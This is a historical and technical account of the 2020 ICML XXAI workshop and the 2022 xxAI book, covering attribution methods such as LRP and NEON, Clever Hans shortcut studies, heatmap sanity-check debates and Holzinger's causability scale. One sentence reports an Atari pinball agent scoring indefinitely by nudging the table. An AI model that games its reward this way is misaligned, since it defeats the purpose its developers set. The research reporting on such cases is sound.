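# The XXAI workshop (2020) and the xxAI book (2022) in the history of interpretability research

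## The 2020 workshop and the book that followed

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people see why a machine-learning model gave an output. On 18 July 2020, five researchers ran a one-day workshop called "XXAI: Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Models and Classifiers" at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main annual meetings in machine learning. The organisers thought XAI had done well at the fairly narrow task of highlighting the parts of a picture that led a neural network to label it as it did. They wanted the field to take on other models and other forms of explanation. Springer published a follow-up book, *xxAI - Beyond Explainable AI*, in April 2022, and it is free to read online.

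People working on these questions had different ideas of what an explanation is for. Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller, in Berlin, were part of a group that had built methods for tracing a model's output back to its input. Andreas Holzinger, in Austria, wanted to judge an explanation by what a particular person understands from it. In the same years, a third set of researchers, mostly outside the workshop, began examining the insides of networks to find the computations they perform. Some did so because they worried that AI systems might acquire aims their developers did not intend.

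### Explainable AI up to 2019

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so even the developers cannot simply look up why the network gave a certain answer. Much of the early work on this problem concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories.

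The usual tool was attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to one output. For example, if a network computes a score for the category "horse" from a photograph, an attribution assigns a number to each pixel. Drawing these numbers over the photograph produces a heatmap that highlights the most influential regions. A viewer may feel reassured if the highlighted region lies on the horse, but if it lies on a caption in the corner, the network has probably learned to use the caption as a shortcut.

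In their editorial in *xxAI*, Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues (2022) sort XAI methods along two axes. The first separates local explanations, which account for a single decision, as a heatmap does, from global ones, which characterise a whole component of the model, whether a neuron, a layer or the entire network. (Statisticians often use "global" differently, for a model's average behaviour over many inputs.) The second axis is timing. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, for a model that wasn't designed to explain itself. The alternative, which the editors call "ante-hoc", is a model designed to produce an explanation as part of each decision, for instance by comparing a new image with typical examples or by working through a decision tree.

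The editors say that most explainability research of the previous decade was post-hoc, and they name attribution and feature visualization as its two main lines. Feature visualization is a global technique in which researchers collect or generate the images that most strongly activate a given unit. The editors also cite several papers that tested popular methods and found faults in them.

The Berlin researchers describe the period in much the same way. *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a history of the field from Samek's institute, Fraunhofer HHI, labels 2012 to 2018 as the phase of explaining individual predictions. Samek's 2024 lecture slides, *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, file attribution under "First Generation XAI" and name its main gap, which is that a local explanation shows where the important features are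 but not what they are or how the model uses them. The slides date from four years after the workshop, so they are weak evidence of what the organisers thought in 2020, but they fit the workshop's programme.

### Earlier meetings and the 2019 book

XXAI followed several years of similar meetings. The editors' list of them includes a 2017 workshop at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, titled "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?". Two years later Samek, Müller and three colleagues edited a Springer volume that reused most of that title, *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*. Two of XXAI's five organisers had already edited a book on explaining deep networks, so the "beyond" in the new title partly meant going beyond their own work.

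The list also includes two workshops from 2019, one on debugging models at the ICLR conference and one on visual models at ICCV. Three other series on it were still running in 2022: a tutorial at the computer-vision conference CVPR, the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, and a workshop at the CD-MAKE conference. Parts of XXAI's agenda had already appeared at these meetings. At the ICLR workshop, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, 2019) presented an early version of a theme that returned at XXAI. The four lecturers at the 2020 CVPR tutorial included Ruth Fong and Bolei Zhou, who both took part in XXAI that summer, and Chris Olah, who introduced "circuits", an early form of the mechanistic approach. The call for the 2020 explainability workshop at CD-MAKE listed "causability", Holzinger's term for how far an explanation gives a particular person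 causal understanding in a particular use.

### The workshop

Five people organised XXAI, according to ICML's *Workshops* listing: Samek, Holzinger, Fong, Taesup Moon and Müller. By the time of the book, Fong was at Princeton and Moon at Seoul National University. The book's title page places the event in Vienna, where ICML had planned to meet, but it was held online. The organisers of ICML's *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery* (2020), a workshop held the day before, told participants that the conference would be fully virtual, and XXAI's poster sessions took place in Zoom rooms. A third workshop, the fifth in a series on human interpretability, also appears on the Friday schedule, ICML's *Workshops Fri*, so XXAI had to distinguish itself from two others on related subjects.

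It did so with three aims, set out on the workshop's page, ICML's *XXAI*:

- Explaining beyond neural-network classifiers. The organisers named random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote on an answer), unsupervised learning, in which a model finds structure in data that carry no labels, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.
- Explaining beyond heatmaps, with structured explanations, question-and-answer or dialogue systems, and arrangements that keep a person in the loop.
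- "Explaining beyond explaining", which meant using explanations to improve models, to verify them and to gain insights.

They also hoped to learn where existing methods fell short and "what kind of theory of XAI is needed".

The programme met the first aim best. Of at least eight invited talks, at least four dealt with something other than classifiers. Montavon (2020), in *XAI Beyond Classifiers*, observed that XAI had so far concentrated on supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and presented a way to explain clustering and anomaly detection. Zhou (2020), in *Interpreting and Leveraging the Latent Semantics in Deep Generative Models*, discussed generative models, which produce new data such as images of faces. Two talks covered reinforcement learning. Hochreiter, in *XAI and Strategy Extraction via Reward Redistribution*, proposed making an agent's strategy readable by immediately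 crediting each action for the reward it will cause. Bastani (2020), in *Interpretable, Robust, and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, argued for control policies in the form of decision trees or short programs.

Five of the twenty posters appeared virtually in ICML's *Poster Session 1* (2020) and fifteen in ICML's *Poster Session 2* (2020). Judging by their titles, seven went beyond classifiers. One, by Dasgupta and colleagues, was on k-means, a standard clustering method, and another, by Brophy and Lowd, was on ensembles of trees. Three were on agents and their policies, including one by Yau and colleagues on explaining an agent's behaviour by the outcomes it intends. The other two were on image captioning and on controllable image generation.

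The second aim fared less well. Several posters offered something other than a heatmap. Zhao's was on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a model's output to change. Karimi and colleagues' was on algorithmic recourse, the related problem of working out what someone could do to get a better decision from a model. But no poster title mentions question answering or a human in the loop, and the nearest to dialogue was a method by Alaniz and colleagues for learning decision trees "through communication". One poster still dealt with combining several attribution methods, and another joined attribution to feature visualization.

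The poster by Anders and colleagues, on using XAI to find and unlearn spurious correlations in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, was the clearest example of the third aim. Sun and colleagues used explanations to help a classifier learn from a few examples in an unfamiliar domain. Bastani's talk covered verification. Two other posters were relevant to the organisers' wish to know where methods fail: "Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard", by Macdonald and colleagues, and one by Molnar and colleagues on pitfalls in interpreting models.

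One poster, by Bhatt and several co-authors (2020), raised a different problem, which was that much of the research on explaining models had yet to reach end users, regulators or anyone else outside the developing organisation. The people who used the techniques were mostly developers, for debugging. Andrus, Bhatt and Xiang (2020) recount in *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* that the poster grew out of a one-day meeting in February 2020 at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in San Francisco. If Bhatt was right, extending XAI to more kinds of model would not by itself bring explanations to the people affected by a decision.

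### The book

Randy Goebel of the University of Alberta joined the five workshop organisers as an editor of the book. Goebel was also a series editor of Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence, the Springer series in which it appeared. The editors acknowledge funding from the Austrian Science Fund, from the German research ministry through the Berlin institute BIFOLD, and from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. Three experts reviewed each paper. A scientific committee of 28 helped with the selection, and ten of its members are also chapter authors.

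The xxAI book has 17 chapters besides the editorial. Holzinger and colleagues say it contains some of the work from the workshop "along with a few other relevant chapters". At least six chapters continue a talk or poster from 2020. Those by Montavon, Zhou, Hochreiter and Bastani continue talks, and those by Molnar and Karimi continue posters.

The first part, "Current Methods and Challenges", has three chapters. Holzinger, Samek and three co-authors introduce engineers and data scientists to 17 explanation methods. One is LIME, which varies an input slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input. Most of the 17 methods score input features in some way. Molnar and colleagues then warn that methods which, like LIME, need only a model's inputs and outputs can mislead when the model generalises badly, when its features depend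 on one another, or when a user reads a causal claim into a result that doesn't support one. The third chapter presents CLEVR-X, a dataset for training systems to justify in ordinary language their answers to questions about images.

The second part, "New Developments in Explainable AI", has eleven chapters. Only four are about kinds of model that XAI had neglected: one on unsupervised learning, one on generative networks and two on reinforcement learning. Kolek and colleagues offer a new mathematical framework for explaining single decisions. It looks for the smallest part of an input that keeps the output nearly unchanged when noise replaces the rest. Karimi and colleagues add causal models to algorithmic recourse. Three chapters use explanations to modify the model itself. In one, Becking and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, the Berlin group's attribution method, to decide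 how coarsely a network can store its weights and which ones it can drop. The last two chapters apply XAI to whale monitoring and climate science, and the whale study relies on heatmaps.

The third part covers law, fairness and the pragmatics of explanation. Hacker and Passoth review what explanations European law requires. Jianlong Zhou, Fang Chen and Holzinger survey how explanations affect whether people judge an AI system to be fair. Tsai and Carroll argue that an explanation can be accurate and complete and still fail to address the concern that prompted it.

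Of the workshop's 2020 aims, the book is strongest on the third. Random forests, first on the organisers' list of neglected models, have no chapter of their own, and neither do dialogue systems, though CLEVR-X comes close to covering them. The editors also reworded the third aim. On the workshop's page, it was to improve models, verify them and get insights, but in the editorial it is to improve "the transparency of AI models" through model development and verification. The two chapters on whales and climate fit the older wording better.

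The editorial also summarises a "Chapter 2" by Bhatt and colleagues that is not in the book. The chapter was to cover explanation techniques that serve developers rather than a system's external users, with lessons from an interview study. The editorial's chapter numbers still include it and run to 18, so its Chapter 6 is the fifth chapter in the book. The summary matches the argument of Bhatt's poster, but the interview study sounds more like an earlier Partnership on AI project from which the February meeting had grown. It is unclear why the chapter is missing. It was the only announced study of how organisations use explanations in practice.

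No chapter title refers to large language models. OpenAI had published GPT-3 about seven weeks before the workshop, and ChatGPT appeared about seven months after the book, so the book came out after the first very large language models but before the public discovered them. The new kinds of model it covers are the ones that seemed neglected in 2020.

Citations of the editorial are a poor measure of the book's reception, since people who use a chapter normally cite that chapter. Chapter citation counts also need care. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, 2020), a version of the pitfalls chapter, had been online since 8 July 2020, ten days before the workshop, and some readers will have cited that version without opening the book.

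## The Berlin group's case: carry relevance scores over to other models

The Berlin researchers met the workshop's first aim by adapting their existing method for explaining image classifiers to other models. In his slides for the CVPR tutorial in June 2021, *XXAI: eXtending XAI towards Actionable Interpretability*, Samek concluded that theory now made it possible to compute meaningful explanations "also beyond deep nets". Under the heading "Utilitarian Perspective", he also offered a criterion for judging them: "Explanations are good if they provide some additional (measurable) advantage."

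The slides also covered narrower tests, such as pixel-flipping, in which researchers replace the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and record how quickly the model's output falls. This tests faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation can meet Samek's utilitarian criterion by helping someone repair or shrink a network, even if its faithfulness is in doubt. His examples included correcting for a flaw in the training images without retraining the model, and deciding which parts of a network to cut using only ten images per class. Near the end he showed an explanation from 2018 and asked whether it was actionable, so he evidently did not think that every heatmap was.

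### Passing a score back through the layers

The group's main method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), dates from 2015. It starts from the score that a network has computed for, say, "horse". It divides that score among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. In their chapter of the book edited by Holzinger and colleagues, Montavon, Kauffmann, Samek and Müller describe the step from one layer to the next, which amounts to this rule:

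R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j z_jk) · R_k

Here R_k is the relevance of unit k in the upper layer, and z_jk is the amount that unit j in the lower layer contributed to activating it, typically j's activation times the weight between them. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and two units below it contributed 2 and 1. They receive 4 and 2. The fractions for each upper unit add up to one, so it passes down exactly what it received, and the pixel scores add up to the network's original output. (In practice, constants in the network or small terms that prevent division by zero can absorb some of the total.)

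LRP needs only one pass forward through the network and one back. Montavon and colleagues say it can explain hundreds of image classifications per second on a graphics processor. Integrated gradients, a rival method that adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a reference input, requires between ten and a hundred evaluations of the model. Exact Shapley values, which come from game theory, require one evaluation for every subset of the input features. Speed matters to the group's case because some of its best results come from explaining thousands of decisions and comparing them.

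Keeping the total constant does not ensure that the scores go to the right features. Any set of fractions that adds up to one keeps the total constant, even a set that gives every pixel the same share.

### Rewriting clusters and outlier detectors as networks

LRP needs layers, and many older models have none. Neuralization-propagation (NEON), which Montavon presented at the workshop, rewrites a model without layers, with no retraining, as a neural network that computes the same function. LRP can then run on that network.

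One such model is kernel density estimation, which measures how typical a data point x is by its closeness to the points in a dataset. Each known point u contributes exp(−γ‖x − u‖²), where γ controls how fast its influence fades with distance, and p(x) is the average of these terms. A low p(x) marks an outlier, but p(x) flattens out near zero, so it hardly distinguishes a strange point from a very strange one. Montavon and colleagues instead use −(1/γ) log p(x), which keeps growing as x moves away from the data. This score can be computed by a two-layer network. The first layer computes the squared distance from x to every known point, and the second takes a "soft minimum", a smooth function dominated by the smallest distances. LRP works backwards through the network. It assigns most of the score to the nearest known points, then divides it among the features according to how much x differs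 from those points on each. If a person differs from the most similar people in the dataset only in height, height gets nearly all of the outlier score.

Explaining why a point is typical was harder. In the obvious network, a big enough change to any one feature brings the score close to zero, so every feature should get an equal share regardless of the data. The chapter's solution is to approximate the model with many random cosine functions, 2,500 in the experiment, and explain the approximation instead.

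The other main example is k-means, which gives each cluster a centre and assigns a point to the cluster whose centre is nearest. NEON measures the evidence for a cluster as the squared distance to the nearest rival centre minus the squared distance to the cluster's own. If two clusters have centres A = (0, 0) and B = (4, 2), the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 to B and 1 + 1 = 2 to A, so the evidence for A is 8. The first feature contributes 9 − 1 = 8 of this and the second 1 − 1 = 0, since the point's second coordinate is halfway between those of the centres. The first feature therefore seems to have determined the assignment.

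The chapter's own rule gives a different answer. The squares of the point's coordinates cancel in the subtraction, which leaves a linear function with weights of −8 and −4 and a constant of 20. The rule divides the evidence in proportion to the squared weights, 64 to 16, so the second feature gets a fifth of it. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019), which introduced NEON for clusters, had used another rule. In its simplest form, that rule multiplies each weight by the feature's value and treats the constant as an extra input.

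| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Constant | Point that (1, 1) is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, feature by feature | 8 | 0 | – | (2, 1), midway between the centres |
| 2022 chapter | 6.4 | 1.6 | – | (1.8, 1.4), the nearest point on the boundary |
| 2019 paper, simplest form | −8 | −4 | 20 | (0, 0), the origin |

Each row adds up to 8. The rows differ because each rule compares the point with a different reference, and k-means itself doesn't determine which reference is right. Kauffmann and colleagues warned that the origin can be far from the data and produce negative scores, as it does here. The later rule avoids negative scores but can hide opposing effects. For example, the point (1, 3) is equally far from both centres, so the evidence is zero. Subtraction correctly shows the two features' opposing effects as 8 and −8, whereas the chapter's rule gives zero for both.

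The chapter's main experiment, on the yearly spending of a wholesaler's 440 customers in six product categories, gave a similar result. One of the two customers examined lay on the border between two clusters, and its scores were zero in every category. The other spent 3 monetary units on fresh products, against an average of 12,000, and 15,601 on frozen ones, about five times the average. Its low spending on fresh products was the main reason for its cluster assignment, but contributed less to its outlier score than Montavon and colleagues had expected. The two results are consistent because members of its cluster averaged only 616 on fresh products, so its spending on frozen products was more unusual among them. Montavon and colleagues suggest that the cluster may consist of small shops with little refrigeration, which is hard to reconcile with this customer's purchases.

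They also applied NEON to features from an image network. They traced the abnormality of a wooden panel to a scratch, and found that a clustering of a kitchen photograph had split the bar chairs into tops and bottoms. The chapter presents these as demonstrations and has no numerical comparison with other methods. They explain that such comparisons are difficult for unsupervised models because deleting the feature that caused an anomaly can introduce a new anomaly.

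The 2019 paper did compare NEON with other methods, using pixel-flipping on handwritten digits. NEON did better than two equally fast gradient-based methods and worse than two much slower ones. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that the slower methods had an advantage because they used the same reference point as the test. The result supports NEON as a good method for its speed. In another experiment, they clustered messages from 20 mailing lists and found that the clusters matched the lists poorly, with a purity of 45%. NEON highlighted "evidence" in two messages from different lists that shared a cluster, along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". Kauffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the clusters were meaningful. They showed only two such pairs of messages, which is weak support, and nobody tested whether the highlighting helped readers understand the clusters.

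### Agents and image generators

Two chapters from outside Berlin extended explanation to other neglected models. The first, from Hochreiter's group in Linz, concerns agents whose reward arrives late. A chess player learns only at the end whether the game was won, which makes it hard to tell which moves mattered. The group's method, RUDDER, trains a network to predict the final return from the steps taken so far, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. If an agent must find a key to reach a treasure, the prediction jumps when it picks up the key, so that step gets the credit. The changes add up to the last prediction, and a final correction covers any difference from the actual return, so the total stays constant, much as it does in LRP. Dinu, Hochreiter and colleagues note that LRP could also assign the credit, but they prefer differences in prediction because LRP would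 let later events affect the credit for earlier ones, which makes the rewards noisier.

Their best-known result, in the video game Minecraft, used a variant named Align-RUDDER. Human demonstrations were too scarce to train the predicting network, so the group replaced it with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare proteins. They turned ten demonstrations into sequences of events, such as gaining a log or a stone pickaxe, and aligned these to find the order the players had in common. Agents then earned rewards for following that order, and they obtained a diamond in 0.1% of cases. The task has 31 sub-tasks, and an agent with an even chance of success at each would get a diamond about once in two billion attempts. The group believed that no method relying purely on learning had mined a diamond before.

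Align-RUDDER brought a measurable advantage, and the shared sequence is easy to read. It showed that most of the expert players used no torches, although they were digging in near darkness. But the sequence describes what successful players did and does not show how an agent's own network chooses its next move.

Zhou's chapter is about generative adversarial networks, which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Each list is a point in the latent space, and the aim is to find directions in that space that change one recognisable property, such as the lighting in a bedroom. One method generates thousands of pictures, uses existing classifiers to label their properties, and fits a flat boundary between the points with and without each property. Moving a point at right angles to the boundary should add or remove the property. To check this, the method moves many points, measures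 how much the classifier's score rises, and keeps only the directions that work. A second method needs no labels. It looks for the directions that the generator's early weights amplify most, but a person still has to work out what each one changes.

Zhou's explanations are controls that a user can operate, not relevance scores. A researcher can test them by changing something and seeing whether the predicted effect follows, a check that attribution lacks. The controls are still imperfect, and Zhou lists changing one property without disturbing others as an unsolved problem.

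### Models that were right for the wrong reasons

The best evidence that relevance scores are useful is that they have exposed faults in models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. LRP showed that one of them, an older type based on Fisher vectors, was mostly using a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the model could no longer recognise the horses in those pictures. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's classification changed from car to horse. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

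The other classifier, a deep neural network, ignored the tag but recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added to make pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it with a procedure that sorts a category's heatmaps into groups, so that a person can look at a few typical cases. In a third case, heatmaps for a network that played Atari Pinball showed that it was ignoring the flippers. It had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table.

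The group then looked for the same fault in unsupervised models. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, found it at least occasionally in every anomaly detector they studied. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) followed with a larger study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The study focused on models that other systems build on, where a single flaw can spread to many applications.

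In the preprint's most alarming example, Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, and tested it on X-rays from two sources. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the more varied source. That source had only 25 negative images, and the classifier wrongly flagged ten of them (40%). An extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar showed that PubMedCLIP was matching COVID-positive X-rays by the text printed on them. Comparing accuracy by source would also have exposed the weakness, but the researchers point out that their analysis did not require knowing where each image came from.

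Their industrial example is supported by more data. They studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects on the five product types, out of 15, where it did well. It missed 4% of defects. LRP showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the detector missed 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects with false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the detector's input largely solved the problem, raising the F1 score to 0.93 with the new shrinking method.

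A similar repair worked on CLIP, a general-purpose model that learns from pictures and their captions. Adding a logo to pictures of trucks cut its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and removing the internal features that responded most to text brought it back to 85.0%. The preprint reports no repair for the X-ray model. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the approach could extend to other kinds of data, including the representations inside language models.

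These studies meet Samek's criterion. In the main cases, the researchers also confirmed what they saw in the heatmaps by changing the input or the conditions and measuring the effect, so their findings don't depend on LRP being faithful.

### Whether heatmaps depend on the model

Critics had meanwhile found that some heatmaps barely depend on the network they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation that helps with debugging should change when the weights do. They randomized the weights, layer by layer or all at once, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. They also compared heatmaps from a normal network with those from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided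 backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Like LRP, which is a separate method, both alter the usual backward pass through a network.

In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), a paper for the same ICML that hosted the workshop, Sixt and colleagues extended the criticism to LRP itself. They found that many methods with a modified backward pass, including common versions of LRP, produce explanations that barely depend on the later layers. Some LRP rules keep only positive contributions, so applying them through many layers multiplies matrices that have no negative entries. The product of many such matrices sends almost any starting vector in the same direction. By the time the scores reach the pixels, it makes little difference whether they began at "horse" or at "dog". The plain rule given earlier largely avoids this problem, since in common networks it amounts to multiplying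 each input by the output's gradient, but its heatmaps tend to be noisy.

The Berlin group replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2022). They showed that a map of random noise does very well on the randomisation test because it changes completely each time, although it explains nothing. They also argued that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers are untouched and units that were strongly active there will probably still have a large effect on the output. Finally, the test ranks methods differently from measures of faithfulness such as pixel-flipping.

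*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also supports part of this reply, reporting that results on the test depend on the data. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed. However, a July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still lists failing the test as a typical fault of modified backward passes, with guided backpropagation as the example.

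Binder's group has the better argument about using the test to rank methods. But a flaw in the test does not invalidate Sixt and colleagues' mathematics, and a positive-only heatmap remains poor evidence of why a network chose one category over another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these methods respond too little to changed weights and that they have found spurious cues. It proposes that their heatmaps show which information a network uses but not how important it is.

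Both findings can be true because they concern different uses of a heatmap. When a heatmap highlights a source tag, researchers can remove the tag and check whether the model's prediction changes. A heatmap is much less useful as reassurance when it highlights the horse, since it might have looked nearly the same if the later layers had learned nothing.

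## Holzinger's case: judge an explanation by what a person understands

Andreas Holzinger judges an explanation by whether the person who receives it understands more as a result. He developed the idea at the Medical University of Graz, where that person was typically a doctor deciding whether to act on a model's output. A heatmap could show exactly which pixels a network relied on and still leave the doctor unable to say why those pixels matter for the patient.

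Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, distinguished explainability, a property of a system, from causability, a property of a person. Explainability means highlighting the parts of an input or model that contributed to a result. Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives an expert the level of causal understanding needed for a particular use, and does so effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction. They modelled the term on usability, which also depends on the user and the purpose. The same heatmap may therefore have high causability for a radiologist and none for a patient, so on this view a hospital cannot tell whether an explanation has worked by examining the software alone.

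To show what doctors expect from each other, they asked an experienced pathologist to justify a diagnosis of alcoholic steatohepatitis, a fatty and inflamed liver caused by drinking. The pathologist listed about a dozen findings, including fat taking up roughly 30% of the tissue and white blood cells surrounding swollen liver cells. Some findings were normal, such as the intact architecture of the lobules. A heatmap can highlight a region, but it cannot show that the region is normal or that one finding led to another.

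Most machine-learning models rely on correlations, whereas the pathologist relies on a causal understanding of the disease. Holzinger and his co-authors concluded that the causability of a machine's explanation can be measured only if the model is causal or someone has worked out how it maps onto the expert's understanding. This condition is demanding, and they acknowledged that most models are not causal.

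The article is less clear about which causes the doctor should understand. The source tag in the Berlin group's horse photographs caused the classifier's answer, though it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a horse. A doctor needs to know both what caused the model's answer and whether that cause has anything to do with the illness. Attribution can help identify the cause, but judging its relevance takes medical knowledge.

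### From Graz to the book

Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, called heatmaps and similar methods "excellent pre-processing steps". He wanted interfaces that would let a doctor ask why the cells in a picture are smaller and closer together, and what the model would conclude if they were slightly bigger. He also rejected Cynthia Rudin's advice to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, arguing that hospitals would lose the best-performing methods. His own 2019 article weakens this argument, because it describes interpretable models that matched the accuracy of the best opaque ones on records of hundreds of thousands of patients. The argument is more plausible for medical images, where his examples of high performance all came from neural networks.

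The 2019 article described a need "to go beyond explainable AI", and the book's title uses almost the same words. In the preface, Holzinger and colleagues call for extending XAI with causability, measuring the quality of explanations and building better interfaces between people and AI. They also recommend a human in the loop, which they say helps "sometimes – not always of course". This person is an expert who contributes experience and a sense of context while the system learns or decides.

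Holzinger's influence is easiest to see in the book's third part. Law and fairness, which none of XXAI's three aims mentioned, were both listed as topics for CD-MAKE's *Workshop on explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Holzinger and Randy Goebel co-chaired in 2020. Hacker and Passoth's chapter follows European rules on explanation from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, to the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Holzinger co-wrote the chapter on fairness, which focuses on how people judge a system. Tsai and Carroll's chapter on pragmatics comes closest to causability, since they too judge an explanation by whether it meets the listener's concern.

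CD-MAKE, a conference on machine learning and knowledge extraction that Holzinger organises, also connected him to Berlin. Samek sat on the 2020 workshop's programme committee. Montavon's keynote at the conference that year, *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, covered explaining image classifiers and extending the approach to whole datasets and unsupervised models, much the same subject as his XXAI talk. The connection lasted until at least 2024, when Holzinger and Samek both co-authored *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024), a manifesto of open problems.

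### The System Causability Scale

If causability is the goal, researchers need a way to measure it. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) proposed a questionnaire called the System Causability Scale. (This is Heimo Müller of Graz, not Klaus-Robert Müller of Berlin.) The questionnaire is adapted from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item form from 1986 for rating products. Users rate ten statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree", and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

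The paper reports one application, in which a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool. The tool estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, cholesterol and smoking.

| Statement, in brief | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
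| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use the explanations with what I already knew | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly | 3 |
| I needed no more references, such as guidelines | 4 |
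| I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43/50 = 0.86. Scores run from 0.2 to 1, so they aren't percentages, and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.6. Holzinger and his co-authors also warn that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which would make adding up the ratings questionable.

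The content of the items is a bigger problem, because only two of the ten mention causes. If a user strongly disagrees that the explanations helped with causality but strongly agrees with the other nine statements, the score is 46/50 = 0.92. This is higher than the doctor's score, even though the explanations failed to help with causality, which the scale is named after. The statements are also all favourable, so a user who tends to agree with any statement will produce a high score. In the older usability scale, half of the statements are unfavourable.

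Even with better items, a questionnaire of this kind measures whether people feel they understand. A doctor who finds a wrong explanation clear, quick and consistent with prior knowledge can honestly give it full marks. Detecting the error would require a task with a right answer, such as predicting what the model will do with a different patient or spotting a case it has got wrong. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, a later paper on the same programme, warns that explanations made after the fact can feed confirmation bias and lead pathologists to false interpretations.

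Researchers have kept using the scale. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) translates it into Italian and cites a study in which 11 pathologists rated a tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay people who saw explanations gave higher ratings on the causality item, but the differences between groups were small. Participants who intervened in the model gave lower ratings on five items, including whether they had understood the explanations. Intervening may have confused them or shown them how little they had understood, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

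### Whether people can spot a wrong prediction

Ruth Fong, one of XXAI's organisers, helped to run a more demanding test. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies comparing four methods, each study with 50 participants recruited through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. GradCAM draws heatmaps for an ordinary network. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and can display that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a new image with typical patches from the training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree.

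In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct answer, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers mainly used photographs of bird species and hid the species names so participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

| Method | Judged right when the model was right | Judged right when the model was wrong | Picked the correct answer of four, model right | Picked the correct answer of four, model wrong |
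|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

With every method, participants believed most of the wrong predictions. GradCAM's heatmaps helped them find the right answer when the model was right, but when it was wrong, participants did about as well as if they had guessed. On those same wrong predictions, they could identify the model's answer 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The heatmaps thus helped people see which answer the model had chosen, but not that it was wrong. Holzinger had described this gap between explainability and causability.

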